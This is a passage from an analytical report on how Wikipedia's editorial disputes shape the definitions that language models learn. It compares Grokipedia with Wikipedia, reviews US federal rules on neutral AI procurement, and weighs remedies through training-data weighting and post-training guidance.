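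The Croatian edition had talk pages, administrators and a neutrality policy throughout. A recorded consensus is therefore weak evidence of neutrality if the people who formed it had driven out everyone else. A group would find it much harder to capture the whole English edition, but it might only need to capture the articles on obscure concepts. Few people watch those articles, and they contain the definitions a model is most likely to repeat.

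### Grokipedia as a comparison

xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Because its software began with Wikipedia's articles and rewrote many of them, researchers can see what changes when a language model replaces the editors.

Grokipedia kept much of Wikipedia's content. *What did Elon change?* compared nearly all of the 885,279 articles that Grokipedia had at launch with their Wikipedia counterparts. It split each article into passages and scored how similar they were in meaning. The average score was 0.90 for articles with a notice crediting Wikipedia and 0.77 for the rest. Some articles without the notice still contained exact copies of Wikipedia text, including one on an Indian power station that repeated the grammatical mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

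Grokipedia's articles were most similar to Wikipedia's in the introduction, and the similarity fell steadily through the rest of the article. Grokipedia may therefore keep much of Wikipedia's opening definition even when it changes the framing further down. However, its articles on controversial topics and elected officials were less similar to Wikipedia's than its other articles.

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. The software was more likely to rewrite articles that had many references or that editors had recently fought over, and less likely to rewrite very popular ones. Hadad and colleagues also mapped who does what to whom in articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The stories were largely the same in both encyclopedias, but Grokipedia's introductions used different amounts of praise and conflict language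 on some topics.

The sources changed more. *What did Elon change?* found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. This test favors Wikipedia because it uses Wikipedia's own blacklist, but reliability ratings from outside experts gave a similar result. The journalist Bill Adair (2026) sees some value in the wider search, arguing in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

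As for political slant, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, summarise two earlier studies that found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. A later study found that this average hides a different pattern. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supported conservatives and the probability that its author supported liberals:

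lean = average probability of supporting conservatives − average probability of supporting liberals

lean shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean

In February 2026, Grokipedia's version was further right for 89% of Republicans, by 0.126 on average, and for 53% of Democrats, whose average barely moved. Koch and Posztos then compared the shift with each politician's voting record in Congress, which a standard score places between about −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative). In November, the best-fitting line was:

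lean shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

Between Wikipedia and Grokipedia, a Republican with a conservatism score of 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, and a Democrat with a score of −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, so moderate Democrats tend to move right and more liberal ones left, which is why the Democrats' average hardly changes. Grokipedia's lean rises about twice as steeply with a politician's conservatism as Wikipedia's does. Republicans in races where Elon Musk's political group spent heavily had no detectable extra shift.

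Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia introduces him as a "longstanding pro-life advocate". Apart from the general shift to the right, this might pass a test of equal treatment, because politicians on both sides are described in their own supporters' language. It would do worse on a test of proportion, since supporters' language is only part of what reliable sources contain. The classifier cannot fully distinguish describing a politician's views from endorsing them, so some of the difference may come from Grokipedia's longer accounts of what politicians believe.

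Grokipedia also shows what can happen to an encyclopedia without a working community. It largely stopped processing readers' suggested corrections in April 2026, according to an investigation by the website Lawfare, reported in Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026). The investigators submitted a well-sourced correction about SpaceX's stock market launch in June, and it stayed "in review" along with other users' requests for the same change.

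### Critics and defenders

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, is its best-known critic. In his 2025 "Nine Theses", he called for an end to source blacklists, a return to the site's original neutrality policy, and competing articles on the same subject. His best argument is that "proportion to reliable sources" is circular if a small group of mostly anonymous editors decides what is reliable.

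Editors banned Sanger from Wikipedia indefinitely in June 2026. He had proposed a project to protect what he called "currently disfavoured views and groups". Editors said he had recruited supporters for it outside Wikipedia. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reports that Sanger denied this and described the site as "mob-rule anarchy".

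Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, defended the ban in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). Gustafson says proposing the project broke no rule, but recruiting selected outsiders can rig a discussion and makes it harder for other editors to see who is taking part. Gustafson argues that the rules already let anyone correct a slant by finding better sources, though this takes skill and patience. Gustafson concedes that less popular articles do not reliably get enough attention, and describes repairing biased ones on subjects including AI regulation.

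If Wikipedia allowed competing articles, as Sanger proposes, a language model would train on two or more Wikipedia definitions of a concept, and its default might depend on which one other websites copied most. Readers could compare the articles side by side, but a model's short answer usually starts with one definition.

In August 2025, two House Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation as part of an investigation into organised efforts to manipulate articles, and asked for information about editors. The Croatian case supports their concern that a coordinated group can go unchecked for years. But Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argues that the First Amendment gives Congress no authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. Exposing editors' identities could also drive cautious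 volunteers away from contested subjects and leave those articles to the most committed partisans.

The Wikimedia Foundation defends Wikipedia mainly by pointing to its open process. Anyone can inspect an article's history, sources and disputes, whereas a reader of Grokipedia sees the result but not the argument behind it. When Grokipedia launched, the foundation added that even Grokipedia needed Wikipedia to exist, and the copied articles support this. In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia*, Taha Yasseri, who helped develop the mutual-revert score for finding disputed articles, accepts that Wikipedia is biased but calls it self-correcting. He doubts that a model trained on biased text can do better. Greenstein and Zhu's results suggest that correction is slow for any one article, so Yasseri's point is more reassuring about the encyclopedia as a whole than about a particular definition.

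### US rules on AI that the government buys

A US executive order of July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

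In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts for language models must require compliance. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it.

The rules have since become less uniform. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a standard contract clause that drew complaints from technology companies. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version drops the ban on partisan judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government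 can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and the law firm Wiley says in its alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that formal rulemaking will follow.

A day later, the Pentagon issued its own guidance, which keeps the original principles. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) reports that compliance is mandatory, although buyers can adapt the template contract language to each purchase. A company could therefore face different wording depending on which part of the government is buying.

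None of these documents settles which standard of neutrality applies to a contested concept. The principle of truth-seeking is closest to the standard of agreement with experts, and ideological neutrality is closest to equal treatment, so the two principles can conflict just as the standards do. One of the tests the memo suggests uses pairs of prompts on political topics. Such a test can compare requests for poems about a Democrat and a Republican, but "What is cultural Marxism?" has no obvious counterpart on the other side.

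The word "intentionally" also matters, because a developer who did not plan for a model to learn a definition from Wikipedia has arguably not encoded a judgement on purpose. A developer who lowers Wikipedia's weight to change the model's politics may find that harder to argue. The required disclosures would not necessarily reveal Wikipedia's influence. Vendors must supply a summary of the model, system or data, but the memo does not require them to state how much of the training data came from each source.

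### Changing the training data

The most obvious remedy is to give Wikipedia less weight. Suppose a model trains on 900 passages that define a concept, of which 100 come from a Wikipedia snapshot, 200 from copies of Wikipedia on other websites, and 600 from independent sources. If every passage counts equally, these invented figures give:

| Change to the Wikipedia snapshot | Passages with Wikipedia's definition | Their share of the total |
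|---|---|---|
| None | 300 of 900 | 33% |
| Half the weight | 250 of 850 | 29% |
| Removed | 200 of 800 | 25% |

Removing the snapshot lowers the share by only eight percentage points, because the copies remain. Those copies may be older, so the model could learn an outdated version of the same definition. The developer would also reduce the weight of millions of uncontroversial articles to change that of a few disputed ones. Lowering the weight of particular articles would avoid this, but someone at the company would have to choose them, and that editorial decision would receive less public scrutiny than Wikipedia's.

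Adding other encyclopedias helps only if they are independent of Wikipedia. Grokipedia's introductions are often close to Wikipedia's, so adding it could reinforce the definition that the developer wanted to balance. A separately written encyclopedia would add more variety, though developers may have to pay for a licence, and it would reflect its own editors' choices.

Developers can easily find different accounts of contested concepts in other language editions of Wikipedia. Bayer summarises a study of how the Chinese, Korean and English editions describe Balhae, an ancient kingdom whose heritage both China and Korea claim. The English edition calls it multi-ethnic and has a separate article on the controversies, while the Chinese and Korean editions frame its history differently. Training on all three could teach a model that the kingdom's identity is disputed, but it could also teach the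 model to give each side's account in that side's language, as models already do with some disputed territories. Giving small editions extra weight also risks amplifying one that a faction controls. Before 2020, favouring the Croatian edition in this way would have taught a model more of its nationalist history.

A developer can remove old copies of Wikipedia articles from the web text used for training and keep one recent version of each. This would address a narrower problem by stopping a model from favouring a title or definition that editors had abandoned years earlier. Finding the old copies takes some computation and risks deleting pages that merely quote Wikipedia.

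A newer version of an article is not necessarily more neutral. People who want competing views treated equally will prefer the older lead of the Gaza genocide article, which attributed the accusation to those making it. Using the text that is live on one day also rewards anyone who edits just before the snapshot. A developer could instead use the version that lasted longest during the previous year. That would filter out brief edits, but it would delay legitimate changes, such as the one from "Kiev" to "Kyiv", by months.

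### Changing the answers

A developer can have the assistant mention the dispute without changing the training data. If asked about the leaked climate emails, the assistant could explain that many people call the affair "Climategate" and that Wikipedia's editors chose a more descriptive title. This gives readers information that a single default leaves out, and it fits the federal requirement to acknowledge uncertainty.

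Mentioning every objection makes an assistant's answer longer and can make a fringe claim look like half of a real debate. If the assistant mentions only serious disputes, somebody has to define "serious", and Wikipedia's records could help with that. A developer could flag concepts whose articles have had a closely argued rename request, then check whether reliable sources outside Wikipedia also disagree about the name. This would miss disputes that Wikipedia's editors never noticed, and people could start rename requests just to trigger the flag.

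The assistant must also call the subject something before it can explain that the name is disputed. A plain description, such as "the emails leaked from a British climate research centre in 2009", often works in the first sentence but is awkward in a headline, a table or a short summary.

Written rules for post-training can make such habits more consistent. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible, and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This combines two of the standards, since it calls for something like equal treatment unless there is a consensus to follow. For the Gaza article, the rule narrows the argument to whether the conclusions of genocide scholars and a United Nations commission amount to a consensus, but it cannot settle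 that question.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five broad values, including honesty and transparency. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a case. A model that uses judgement may handle an unfamiliar dispute better than one that follows a fixed rule. But outsiders can't predict from a broad value which name a model will use, so they will find it harder to tell whether an answer follows the document.

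Post-training is much cheaper than changing the pretraining data and retraining the model, and developers can revise it when a rule works badly. Its main weakness is that it may change what a model says about a dispute without changing the categories the model uses elsewhere. An assistant might give a balanced answer to "What is cultural Marxism?" but still file every book on the subject under "conspiracy theories" when a librarian asks it to sort a catalogue. Developers should therefore test tasks where the user never mentions the dispute, such as sorting, summarising and writing headlines. If the old default persists there, they can add those tasks to post-training before paying to change the corpus.
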